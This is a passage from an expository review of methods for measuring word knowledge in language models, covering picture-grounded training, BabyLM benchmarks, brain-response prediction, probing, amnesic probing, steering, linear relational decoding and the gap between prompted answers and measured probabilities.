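Differences in random starting values explain very little of why the correlation is only 0.70. A common correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which raises it only to 0.70 / √(0.92 × 0.96), or about 0.74. Pictures and text therefore teach a model different things about which words are alike. GIT's correlation of 0.95 is nearly as high as the correlation between two copies of the text-only model, so GIT seems to have learned almost all its word knowledge from the captions and made little use of the pictures.

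For each of the 2,057 word pairs, Zhuang and colleagues compared the pair's rank in the human ratings with its rank in the model's judgements. If people put *sun* and *sunlight* first and the model puts them 40th, the difference is 39. The smaller the difference, the more human-like the model is on that pair. They then tested whether the difference could be predicted from how concrete and frequent the words are, how early people learn them and how many people know them.

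Concreteness was the best predictor of how human-like the single-word CLIP model was, but had no connection with how human-like the text-only model was. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that learning from pictures helps with concrete words in particular. The effect is in the direction they describe, but it is tiny. With an R² of 0.021, concreteness explains about 2 percent of the variation between pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. A correlation of that size across 2,057 pairs is very unlikely to be chance. MEN may understate the effect, because most of its words are concrete nouns, and a predictor that hardly varies can't explain much.

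The difference is clearer for verbs and colours. On SimVerb-3500, the single-word models did significantly worse than the text-only ones, probably because a still photograph shows little of an action. On SimLex-999, they did better on nouns and worse on verbs. They also did badly on the colour words in MEN. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people rate *red* and *green* as related because both are colours, while a model that learned the words from pictures gives too much weight to how different they look.

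### What an average would hide

It is tempting to reduce all this to one number, and competitions need one to rank their entries. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train models on about as much language as a child gets, reports such averages. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) lists results for models that had pictures as well as text, on a vocabulary test, a grammar test called TROG and a test based on the THINGS collection of objects:

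| Model | Average | Vocabulary | Grammar | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo entry | 49.0 | 66.4 | 34.2 | 46.5 |
| GIT entry | 48.1 | 84.9 | 35.5 | 23.8 |
| Flamingo baseline | 50.5 | 80.7 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

The averages put the two entries within a point of each other, but one is 18 points ahead on vocabulary and the other nearly 23 points ahead on objects. Someone who needs a model for one of these tasks would choose badly by the average. (The published table prints 59.5 as the baseline's average, but its three scores average 50.5.)

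Averaging the MIT tests would be worse still, because they don't share a scale. The scores are a correlation, an F1, the share of correct labels and the overlap between two lists of properties. A gain of 0.05 on one test isn't equivalent to the same gain on another, so any average depends on how the researcher weights them. Averaging would also have hidden the main finding, because the single-word models gained on two tests and lost on two.

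A profile makes it easy to invent explanations for differences that arose by chance. With six tests, four methods and six dataset sizes, some such differences will appear. The pattern in the MIT study is more trustworthy than most because Zhuang and colleagues repeated the important comparisons on other data, using BLESS and ROOT09 for relations and SimLex-999 for similarity.

### Wear your shoes, eat your shoes

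Probes and cosines do not test whether a model can use a word in a sentence. The context test checks this with pairs such as *Wear your shoes* and *Eat your shoes*, built around 140 nouns, 80 verbs and 60 adjectives that young children know.

Zhuang and colleagues built the sentence pairs automatically, with Meta's OPT-6.7B as the judge. They used its surprisal *S*, which is −log of the probability it gives a sentence. For the word *shoes* and a second word such as *sandwich*, the steps were:

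1. Collect real sentences with *shoes* from an online dictionary of example sentences.
2. Put *sandwich* in place of *shoes* in each one, and keep the 20 sentences where OPT most prefers *shoes*. *Wear your shoes* would do well here, since *Wear your sandwich* is odd.
3. Try every possible replacement for each of the other words, such as *Eat your shoes*, and compute the surprisal of the same sentence with *sandwich*, *Eat your sandwich*.
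4. Keep the replacement with the lowest value of 1.5 × *S*(new sentence with *sandwich*) − *S*(original sentence with *sandwich*).

The second term in step 4 is the same for every replacement in a given sentence, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rule picks the replacement that OPT rates best for *sandwich* and doesn't take into account how odd *Eat your shoes* is. For words as different as these that hardly matters, but for *shoes* and *boots* the best replacement for one is likely to suit the other too, and *Polish your shoes* would then count as the wrong answer.

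The real sentence in each pair was written by a person, and the wrong one was chosen by OPT. Zhuang and colleagues describe no check by human readers, so the score measures agreement with a mixture of human writing and OPT's predictions. A model that disagrees with the key may lack knowledge of the word, or the "wrong" sentence may be perfectly good. Nobody knows what score a careful human reader would get, so it is hard to say how far any model falls below a good score.

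Zhuang and colleagues report 280,000 sentence pairs for nouns, but 140 target nouns with 20 second words each and 20 sentence pairs per combination should give 56,000. The reported total would fit 100 second words per noun. The totals for verbs and adjectives are roughly consistent with the stated numbers of words and pairs.

On this test, CLIP and Flamingo did worse than the text-only models, and GIT only matched its text-only counterpart. The CLIP result is the weakest evidence because CLIP doesn't give sentences a probability. Zhuang and colleagues instead cut each sentence into three-word pieces and scored how well CLIP matched each piece to an average picture for its middle word. That method could fail even if CLIP has learned what people do with shoes.

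### Predicting brain activity

The last test compares models with brains. In a 2018 study, people read short passages in a scanner, which recorded their brain activity after each sentence. One experiment used 384 sentences and the other used 243. For each sentence, Zhuang and colleagues took the model's vector at the last token and trained a linear regression to predict the activity at every point in the brain's language areas. They tested the regression on passages not used to train it. To score it, they correlated the predicted and actual activity, then divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

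All the models did better with more training data. CLIP learned less efficiently than the others, which scored about the same as each other at 2.1 million pairs. Zhuang and colleagues take this to mean that pictures don't help models process words in context.

The test probably does not measure that. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings with GPT2-XL, a much larger model. They first found that earlier studies had put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets, which lets a predictor exploit the similarity between brain scans taken close together in time. A predictor that used only this similarity, with no information about the language, beat GPT2-XL in both experiments.

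Zhuang and colleagues say they split the data by whole passages, which avoids the problem. But they also say they followed the procedure of an earlier study by Kauf and colleagues, and Feghhi and colleagues list that study among those that shuffled sentences. If the MIT scores came from shuffled sentences, we could learn little about language from them.

Even with whole passages held out, simple properties explained most of GPT2-XL's success:

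| Information given to the predictor | Share of GPT2-XL's success explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its place in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, length and position explained practically everything. The figures could differ for the small MIT models, which Feghhi and colleagues didn't test. Still, a score on these recordings mostly reflects which words are in the sentence, and much less how they are combined, so the brain test is partly another test of single words.

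*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a University of Melbourne study that removed this shortcut by keeping the words nearly constant. James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki wrote 108 sentences in six groups. The sentences in each group share most of their words but differ in meaning, as in *The cameraman brought the equipment to the director* and *The director brought the cameraman to the equipment*. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner, and the researchers checked whether sentences with similar brain activity also had similar vectors.

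For sentence pairs that share most of their words, the best match to activity in the language areas came from a method that labels who did what to whom and keeps a separate word vector for each role. Its correlation with that activity was 0.07, compared with −0.05 for the vectors of language models and −0.20 for plain averages of word vectors. Language models clearly do better than the averages, which ignore word order, but their vectors for sentences with swapped roles are more alike than the brain's responses to those sentences. All the correlations are small, though, and the comparison uses whole vectors, so it can miss information about roles that a probe could still find. The results do show why a good score on the 2018 recordings can't settle how a model handles sentences, since a model can do well there by registering which words are present.

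### Grounding the first layer

In 2024 the MIT group used the profile from their first study to design a better way for language models to learn from pictures. Single words had worked well with pictures and whole captions for predicting text, so the group tried to keep both. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024) describes the method, LexiContrastive Grounding.

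The model is trained to predict the next token of each caption and, at the same time, to match tokens with pictures. The matching uses only the output of the first layer, which leaves the later layers to process the sentence. The first layer can look back at no more than two earlier tokens, so each token's vector contains little from the rest of the sentence. In each batch, every token's vector should match its own picture better than the other pictures, and every picture should match the tokens of its own caption better than those of other captions. The total loss is the next-token loss plus 0.3 times the picture loss.

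The group tested it on four of the six original tests, leaving out parts of speech and brain responses. On relatedness and listed properties, the new models did better than the text-only ones at every dataset size, so the gain no longer faded at 50 million tokens. On relations and fitting contexts, where pictures hadn't helped before, they did slightly but significantly better when data were scarce. Versions with a different weight for the picture loss, with full attention in the first layer, or with the pictures attached to a later layer generally did worse. But the group compared these versions on the same tests it reports, so choosing a weight of 0.3 may have made the final scores slightly too high.

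They also trained models on a mixture of captions and ordinary text without pictures, from either e-books or recorded talk with children. They then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p(next token). A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. LexiContrastive Grounding lowered perplexity on unseen text by about 5 percent, which would lower a perplexity of 40 to 38. The gain is modest, but it is arguably the most important result of the two studies because it comes from ordinary text prediction, without any word list or probe. It was larger for concrete words than for abstract ones.

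Results were still uneven across the tests. On verbs, the new models did about as well as the text-only ones, an improvement on the losses in 2023. On relations, a rival method did best in the mixed setting. It links each token to a picture and trains the model to predict that picture along with the next token.

The method has not transferred well so far. In *Looking to Learn*, Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025) added it to a model for the BabyLM Challenge. The model's score on BLiMP, a grammar test of paired sentences, fell by 4.06 points to 70.27, and its score for answering questions about pictures fell from 50.02 to 36.62. Their possible explanations include too little data, a limit of ten passes through it, and the use of a single vector for each picture. The single vector can't fully explain the drops, since the MIT group also used one. Ganescu and colleagues didn't run any of the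 word tests, so their model may have learned words better even though it did worse on grammar.

### What later studies kept

Most later work has used only one test from the suite, most often word similarity, which needs no probe and runs in minutes. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, combined it with Zorro, a grammar test with a simple vocabulary. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on five kinds of text, about 29 million words of each. Their similarity score differs from the MIT one because it averages the correlations on five collections, including MEN, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500.

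| Training text | Grammar (chance is 50%) | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded talk with children | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Conversations written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Even two tests show much more than one. The first three models are indistinguishable on grammar, but their similarity scores run from 0.24 to 0.42. With RoBERTa in place of GPT-2, the GPT-4 conversations gave the best grammar score (78.5 percent against 60.8 for Wikipedia), while Wikipedia gave the best word similarity score (0.34 against 0.27). A researcher who used only one of the tests would have recommended the wrong text for the other purpose. Averaging the similarity scores also hides a difference between tests, since placing *coffee* near *cup* raises a model's score on MEN and lowers it on SimLex-999.

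Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on the language that individual children hear, using transcripts of videos recorded from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking families. A model trained on one family's transcripts, 142,000 tokens on average, scored 55.2 percent on grammar and 0.05 on word similarity. A model trained on all the families' transcripts, 2.8 million tokens, scored 67.1 percent and 0.15. Grammar scores rose steadily with more data, but word similarity scores rose more slowly and remained very low.

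Scores this close to zero are hard to interpret. The 2024 study reports each model's score at its best layer, and if *Baby Scale* does the same, picking the best layer would tend to raise the score of a model with no word knowledge slightly above zero. So the difference between 0.05 and 0.08 for two mixtures of families probably means nothing, but the rise to 0.15 is several times larger than the variation between random starts.

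Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, used the similarity test to check whether learning a second language interferes with the first. They trained GPT-2 on 50 million words of English plus the same amount of Spanish, Chinese or Dutch. It scored about the same on English word similarity as a model trained on the English text alone. They removed words that the model reads in several pieces, which avoids one distortion but also makes the test easier, because the remaining words tend to be common.

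Zeng and colleagues found that models never trained on Chinese still scored above zero on Chinese word similarity. They explain that related Chinese words often share a character, so two words can have similar vectors only because they are partly written the same way.

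## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A model can hold information about a word and never use it. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers. The first records how frequent the word is, and the second is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. To score a possible next word, the model multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0, and adds the results. A probe on these vectors separates nouns from verbs perfectly, but flipping the sign of the second number in every vector would not change the model's predictions.

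Ordinary training can also leave information in a network's vectors that its task doesn't need, when the vectors are larger than the task requires. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained a small network to decide whether two strings, such as *ab* and *ba*, began with the same letter. Every string began with *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of them. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could tell well above chance which strings contained one. Networks with smaller vectors did the main task equally well but kept less information about the *c*.

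They found the same with English sentences. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ravichander and colleagues selected the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help, and trained networks on those pairs alone. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. A probe then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences, with different verbs in its training and test data. They repeated this for singular and plural subjects and objects. One type of network gave these probe accuracies, in percent, where guessing gets 50:

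| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The selection by tense was imperfect, since the sorting program agreed with the probe's own labels only 89 percent of the time. But a better explanation for the near-identical scores is that the networks started from GloVe vectors, which already held information about tense. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, so the probe on the finished network had mostly been measuring information that came from GloVe.

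Unlike these networks, language models have a task that word class helps with, because some classes rarely follow others. A model therefore probably uses word class somehow, but it may not use the pattern that a probe has found. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, since a model can't use what its vectors lack. But Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a failure to detect something is evidence only about the instrument and the cases tested.

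### Removing part of speech from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They removed a property from BERT's vectors and counted how many words BERT then predicted correctly. For part of speech, the steps were:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a word's tag, one of 12 broad classes, from BERT's final vector.
2. Treat the probe's weights for each tag as a direction, and subtract from every vector the part that lies along those 12 directions.
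3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, because some information usually survives, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common tag.
5. Pass the changed vectors to BERT's last step, which turns them into probabilities for words, and count the correct predictions.
6. Go back to the original vectors, remove the same number of random directions, and count again.

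For a direction *w* of length 1, removal turns a vector *h* into

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*) *w*.

If *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), then *w*·*h* = 2 and *h*′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Now *w*·*h*′ = 0, and the same kind of subtraction gives 0 for every other word, so a probe that relies on this direction can no longer tell words apart.

BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so the most relevant version of the test hides the word that BERT has to predict. In that version, Elazar and colleagues needed 20 rounds to remove part of speech, which took out 240 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. These are the results, in percent:

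| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Correct words before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
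| Whether a phrase ends here | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Probes found the starts of phrases about as accurately as they found parts of speech. But removing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 21 points more than removing random directions did, while for phrase starts the difference was less than one point. The results were similar when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Removing part of speech reduced its accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, compared with 89.7 percent after removing random directions, and removing phrase boundaries raised it very slightly. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

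Removing part-of-speech information from BERT mostly hurt its predictions of grammatical words. Its accuracy on hidden conjunctions dropped from 78.0 to 4.3 percent and on determiners such as *the* from 82.3 to 16.6. On nouns it dropped only from 42.9 to 34.3, and on verbs from 46.7 to 35.0. In some sentences BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*. Elazar and colleagues also removed one distinction at a time. Without the distinction between nouns and everything else, BERT still got 55.8 percent of words right, against 56.1 to 56.5 percent after random removal. Tests of word knowledge consist almost entirely of nouns, verbs and adjectives, the words for which the evidence that BERT uses part of speech is weakest.

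### What else removal takes away

A direction that helps to predict part of speech may also carry other information. For example, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so removing information about one may remove some information about the other. If the model's predictions then get worse, the loss of either could be the cause.

BERT can lose 240 random directions with little harm, so the number removed doesn't by itself explain the 21 points. This control is only partial, because a probe picks directions along which words differ, and random directions mostly aren't like that. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to part of speech but along which the vectors vary just as much.

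As a second answer, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back by attaching 32 trained numbers for it to each damaged vector and retraining BERT's last step. For the 12 classes, accuracy on hidden words rose from 33.3 to 66.5 percent, well above the original 57.0, and they conclude that the loss was due to the missing tags. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The correct tag of a hidden word is new information for BERT, so it would help an undamaged model too, and the retraining may have repaired other damage. They acknowledge that the removal may also take out unrelated properties whose loss the model can make up for when it is given the tag.

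The test could not show whether BERT uses grammatical relations such as subject and object. The procedure removed 820 directions from vectors that have only 768 dimensions, and BERT then got 4.7 percent of hidden words right whether the directions came from the probe or were random.

Removal can also leave some of the information behind. The method stops when a linear probe can no longer find the property, but later layers can use patterns that a linear probe misses. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had rebuilt most of the information from what remained. If removing a property at an early layer lowers the model's performance only slightly, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the property.

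The layer where a probe works best can also differ from the layer where removing the information does the most harm. With hidden words, removing part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. Probe scores alone would not have shown that layer 3 was important.

### Pushing a word from one form to another

Steering changes a vector by adding something to it. Li and Subramani, whose probes found inflection easy to decode, used steering to push words from one inflected form towards another, such as from *-ed* to *-ing*. They averaged the vectors of many *-ing* forms and subtracted the average for *-ed* forms. They then added this difference, *v*, to the vector of a word such as *jumped*:

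*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*,

where λ sets the strength. In most models, λ = 5 was enough to make the change succeed for a large share of the words.

But success meant only that their trained linear probe now preferred *-ing*. Let *s*(*h*) = *w*·*h* + *b* be the probe's score for *-ing* minus its score for *-ed*. After steering,

*s*(*h* + λ*v*) = *s*(*h*) + λ *w*·*v*.

The term *w*·*v* is the average score of the *-ing* forms minus the average score of the *-ed* forms, which is positive for any probe that tells the two apart. With λ = 5, every word's score moves towards *-ing* by five times this difference. If the averages are −1 and 1, a word that starts at −3 ends up at 7. When the probe reads the same layer that was changed, success follows almost entirely from how the probe was trained.

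Li and Subramani found that steering worked less well in the middle layers of models whose vectors vary along very few directions there, although probes stayed accurate at those layers. This finding is about the geometry of the vectors and leaves open whether steering changes what the model does. One could test this by pushing the vector for *dog* towards the plural and checking whether the model then gives *are* a higher probability than *is* as the next word. Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiment with *piano* was a better test of this, because the model had to answer a question about the word after the change.

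### Relations in the model's own predictions

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for relations without training a probe. When a model completes *The superlative form of big is*, it has to get from its vector for *big*, at some middle layer, to the final vector that produces *biggest*. Call the first vector *s* and the second *o*. The layers in between compute a complicated function, *o* = *F*(*s*). Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a much simpler function would do for all adjectives at once:

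*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*.

Each entry of the matrix *W* records how much one number in *o* changes when one number in *s* changes slightly, like the slope of a curve at a point. The researchers averaged these slopes over eight examples of the relation, instead of fitting *W* to correct answers, and averaged the constant *b* in the same way. The slopes came out too shallow, so they multiplied *W* by a factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

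They scored the result in two ways, both of which depend on the model's own next token. Faithfulness is the share of new words for which the simple function predicts the same token as the full model. Causality tests whether the function can also be run backwards. To make the model answer *o*′ instead of *o*, they changed the word's vector by

Δ*s* = *W*<sup>−1</sup>(*o*′ − *o*),

and checked whether the model's top prediction became the new answer. In one example, GPT-J completed *What is the past tense of close? It is* with *closed* before the change and *walked* after it. In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions in *W*, which otherwise add noise.

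| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Person to occupation | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Average of all 47 relations | 0.59 | 0.81 |

In 48 percent of the relations, the function matched the model for a majority of words. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method tested got above 6 percent faithfulness, although GPT-J answered dozens of these correctly. So a model can reliably produce the right word by a computation that a linear map doesn't capture.

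The causality test used replacement of the whole vector as a sensible upper limit. If the vector for *Cat Stevens* replaces the one for *Miles Davis*, the model should say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. For the relations tested, the calculated change worked about as well as this full replacement. Writing the answer's own vector into the same position worked less well, so the edits weren't simply inserting the answer.

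Both scores cover only the items that GPT-J got right, which were about 64 of 100 pairs of opposites and 28 of 241 items about a word's last letter. Hernandez and colleagues also compared only the first token of each answer. This can inflate the scores, as Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. When asked where people went to university, their model began its answer with *University* for 54 of 91 people, so a function could match those first tokens without distinguishing one university from another.

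Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the method to word relations on a larger scale. They adapted a set of analogies with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. In GPT-J, the function matched the model 95 percent of the time on 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, and 61 percent on the rest, which include facts about the world and relations of meaning. Without the constant *b*, the scores fell to 90 and 40 percent. They didn't run the causality test.

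The constant matters because it is the same for every word in a relation. In a test of Llama-7B in several languages, Xia and Kalita found that the function gave the same colour as the model for 70 percent of things with the constant and 19 percent without it. Adding a constant to the word's vector, without the matrix, gave the same colour for 45 percent. Since there are few colours to choose from, a push towards colour words in general is often enough to match the model. Plurals depended much more on the matrix, whose effect varies with the word.

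Rohweder and colleagues examined why the method works for only some relations. With OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness ranged from 7.5 percent for people's fathers to 87.5 percent for capitals. They built a similar map from the neutral phrase *is known for*, which mentions no relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Their explanation is that a relation is easy to decode if the answer is already prominent in the vector for the person or place. They left out relations between words, since *is known for* makes no sense after a verb, so it is not yet known whether this explains the good results for superlatives and plurals.

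The wording of the relation may matter too. Hernandez and colleagues got nearly the same scores with different wordings for the four relations they checked, including 0.93 and 0.92 for superlatives. But Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested four datasets with a different method and found that wording affected some cases more than others, and that results also varied between models and layers. They call the slope-based approximation crude, which is fair because it replaces many layers with one average slope.

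### Which directions matter to the loss

Wang and colleagues approached the question through training. Their part-of-speech result uses a measure they call Concept Energy, which depends on how sensitive the next-token loss is to changes in the model's vectors. For any vector inside the model, the gradient *g* shows how the loss would change if each number in the vector changed slightly. If the loss is sensitive along the directions that a part-of-speech probe uses, training can change the model along them.

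The calculation has three steps. First they compute the share of the gradients' squared length that lies in the probe's directions, *U*:

π = Σ ‖*U*<sup>T</sup>*g*‖² / Σ ‖*g*‖².

Next they compare this share with what the same number of random directions would capture on average, which is *k*/*d* for *k* directions in vectors of *d* numbers:

OE = log<sub>2</sub>(π / (*k*/*d*)).

Finally they subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels:

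Concept Energy = OE<sub>real</sub> − OE<sub>random labels</sub>.

In Pythia-410M, for example, vectors have 1,024 numbers and the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions, so random directions would capture about 1.5 percent. If the real probe's directions captured 6 percent and the control's 3 percent, OE would be about 2 for the real probe and 1 for the control, and Concept Energy would be about 1. The actual values were smaller. After the first 64 training steps, Concept Energy for part of speech was typically 0.38, so the real probe's directions captured about 1.3 times the share that the control's did.

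Wang and colleagues tracked 12 properties, including part of speech, during the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were statistics of word and phrase frequency, four concerned grammar, and three were categories of meaning or types of name. They compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the moment when decodability rose fastest. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and for 9 in the larger one. Part of speech was an exception in both models. The two events coincided in the smaller model, and the peak came slightly later in the larger one.

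However, the order depends on how the peak is dated. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. When Wang and colleagues used the highest peak instead of the first clear one, Concept Energy came first for 8 properties in one model and 7 in the other. When they used the point at which half of the total had accumulated, it came first for only 4 in each model. The saved copies of the models are also far apart, since the number of steps roughly doubles from one to the next. The evidence suggests that the loss becomes sensitive to a property before probes find it easily, but this result depends partly on the choice of the first peak.

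Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a property, because a gradient describes small changes near the current vector and a probe's directions can contain features that only correlate with the label. But Concept Energy does show changes during training that a probe's score can't. Decodability usually rises and then stays high, whereas Concept Energy can fall again, as it does for part of speech, and for word frequency it rises a second time late in training.

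Wang and colleagues also compared the probe curves with the models' predictions. The predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 for the 410M model and at step 128 for the 1B model. After that, they moved away from plain frequencies as the models made more use of context, but word frequency stayed just as decodable. A probe for frequency alone would therefore have missed this change in the models' behaviour.

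Subject-verb agreement showed a gap in the other direction. In the 410M model, a probe's ability to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones improved fastest around step 1,400. Part of this gap may come from a shortcut, since a baseline that used only the last word before the verb was already right 85 percent of the time. Still, for over a thousand steps, a researcher relying only on the probe would have credited the model with an ability that its preferences didn't yet show.

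## Do answers to questions about words match what probes find?

Training a probe requires access to a model's vectors, which the makers of the strongest models keep private. Outsiders can only question these models, by giving them a vocabulary test, asking for a definition, or having them write a sentence containing the word. A model's answers don't always match what its vectors or probabilities suggest.

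### Probabilities and answers

A model computes probabilities from its vectors and uses them to choose the words of its answers. A researcher can check directly whether the model gives *arrow* a higher probability than *interview* after *The archer released the*, or ask the model which of the two words is more likely to come next. To answer well, the model has to have the right probabilities and report them correctly, and it may fail at either.

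Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, ran four experiments, each comparing direct measurements of a model's probabilities with its answers to three wordings of a question. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between two endings for 395 sentences like the one about the archer, judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. The six models were three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

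Measuring a model's probabilities directly generally worked as well as questioning the model, or better. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Other researchers had inferred a lack of knowledge from wrong answers, such as GPT-3's poor judgements of rare grammatical constructions.

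Probabilities are an imperfect measure too, because they depend on how common *interview* and *arrow* are as well as on how well each word fits the archer. The six models are also old, and Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface gave no token probabilities for chat models. OpenAI also stopped giving the probabilities of tokens chosen by the user for one of its remaining GPT-3.5 models.

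Researchers later regained some access to models' probabilities. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (*Can GPT replace human raters?*, 2025) asked three GPT models to rate metaphors and obtained the probabilities of the three likeliest ratings. For *Evolution is a lottery*, GPT-3.5 gave 2 a probability of 0.768, 3 a probability of 0.195 and 1 a probability of 0.037, for a weighted average of 2.158. These probabilities make a rating more precise, but they don't let researchers score a sentence of their choice.

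*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) shows how much results from the two methods can differ. Chang and Bafna tested six open models on translating sentences into English from about 200 languages. In one test, they gave the model a sentence and the start of its English translation, and recorded the probability of the correct next word. In the other, they asked for the whole translation and counted the words the model got right.

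| Model | Probability of the correct word | Words right in the model's own translation |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | 42.7% | 1.1% |
| Aya 101 | 36.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 58.0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 26.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 22.9% | 48.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 17.6% | 25.5% |

BLOOMZ comes first on the probability test and last on the translation test, while the other five models come in the same order on both. Chang and Bafna warn that the probability scores aren't strictly comparable between models. Even so, BLOOMZ assigns so much probability to the correct words that its translation score of 1.1 percent must understate its word knowledge. It probably often failed to produce a translation when asked for one.

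### A benchmark without questions

Waldis and colleagues built Holmes to avoid this problem. It tests models only through linear probes, which don't require them to follow instructions. Its 208 datasets cover 66 phenomena in word forms (morphology), sentence structure (syntax), meaning, reasoning, and the links between sentences (discourse). For each dataset, they computed vectors at the model's last layer, trained a probe on 70 percent of the examples, and tested it on 20 percent. They repeated this with five random starts for each of 59 models, then ranked the models by how often each beat the others.

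The probes did better on word forms and sentence structure than on meaning, reasoning and discourse. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders such as BERT won 52 percent of their comparisons and decoders won 21 percent. Even Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters didn't match the small encoders at tagging 20 very common words, such as *the*. These results probably make decoders look weaker than they are, because their last layer is seldom the best one for word knowledge.

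Waldis and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to do what users ask. On average, the tuning raised the winning rate by 10 percent for word forms and 5 percent for sentence structure, but lowered it by 3 percent for meaning. So training that makes a model better at answering questions about words doesn't necessarily improve what a probe can find about their meaning.

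Holmes shares some grammar tasks with HELM, a benchmark that questions models in words. The two benchmarks' rankings of models on these tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. But most HELM scores on these tasks were worse than random guessing, so HELM's ranking mostly reflects which models could handle the question format. A ranking from a set of school-knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics tests agreed much better with Holmes. Its correlations with the five parts of Holmes ranged from about 0.55 to 0.78 and were highest for reasoning.

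Both teams use Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, but Waldis and colleagues look for competence in the vectors, while Hu and Levy suggest looking in the probabilities of sentences. Probabilities are the better candidate, because a vector can hold information that never affects what the model writes.

### How to mark a definition

Vocabulary tests for people often use closed questions, such as which of four words is closest in meaning to another, or whether a string of letters is a real word. Chang and Bafna mention a 2024 study by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues that gave models existing tests of this kind in English and Spanish. These tests are easy to mark, but a correct answer can be a lucky guess.

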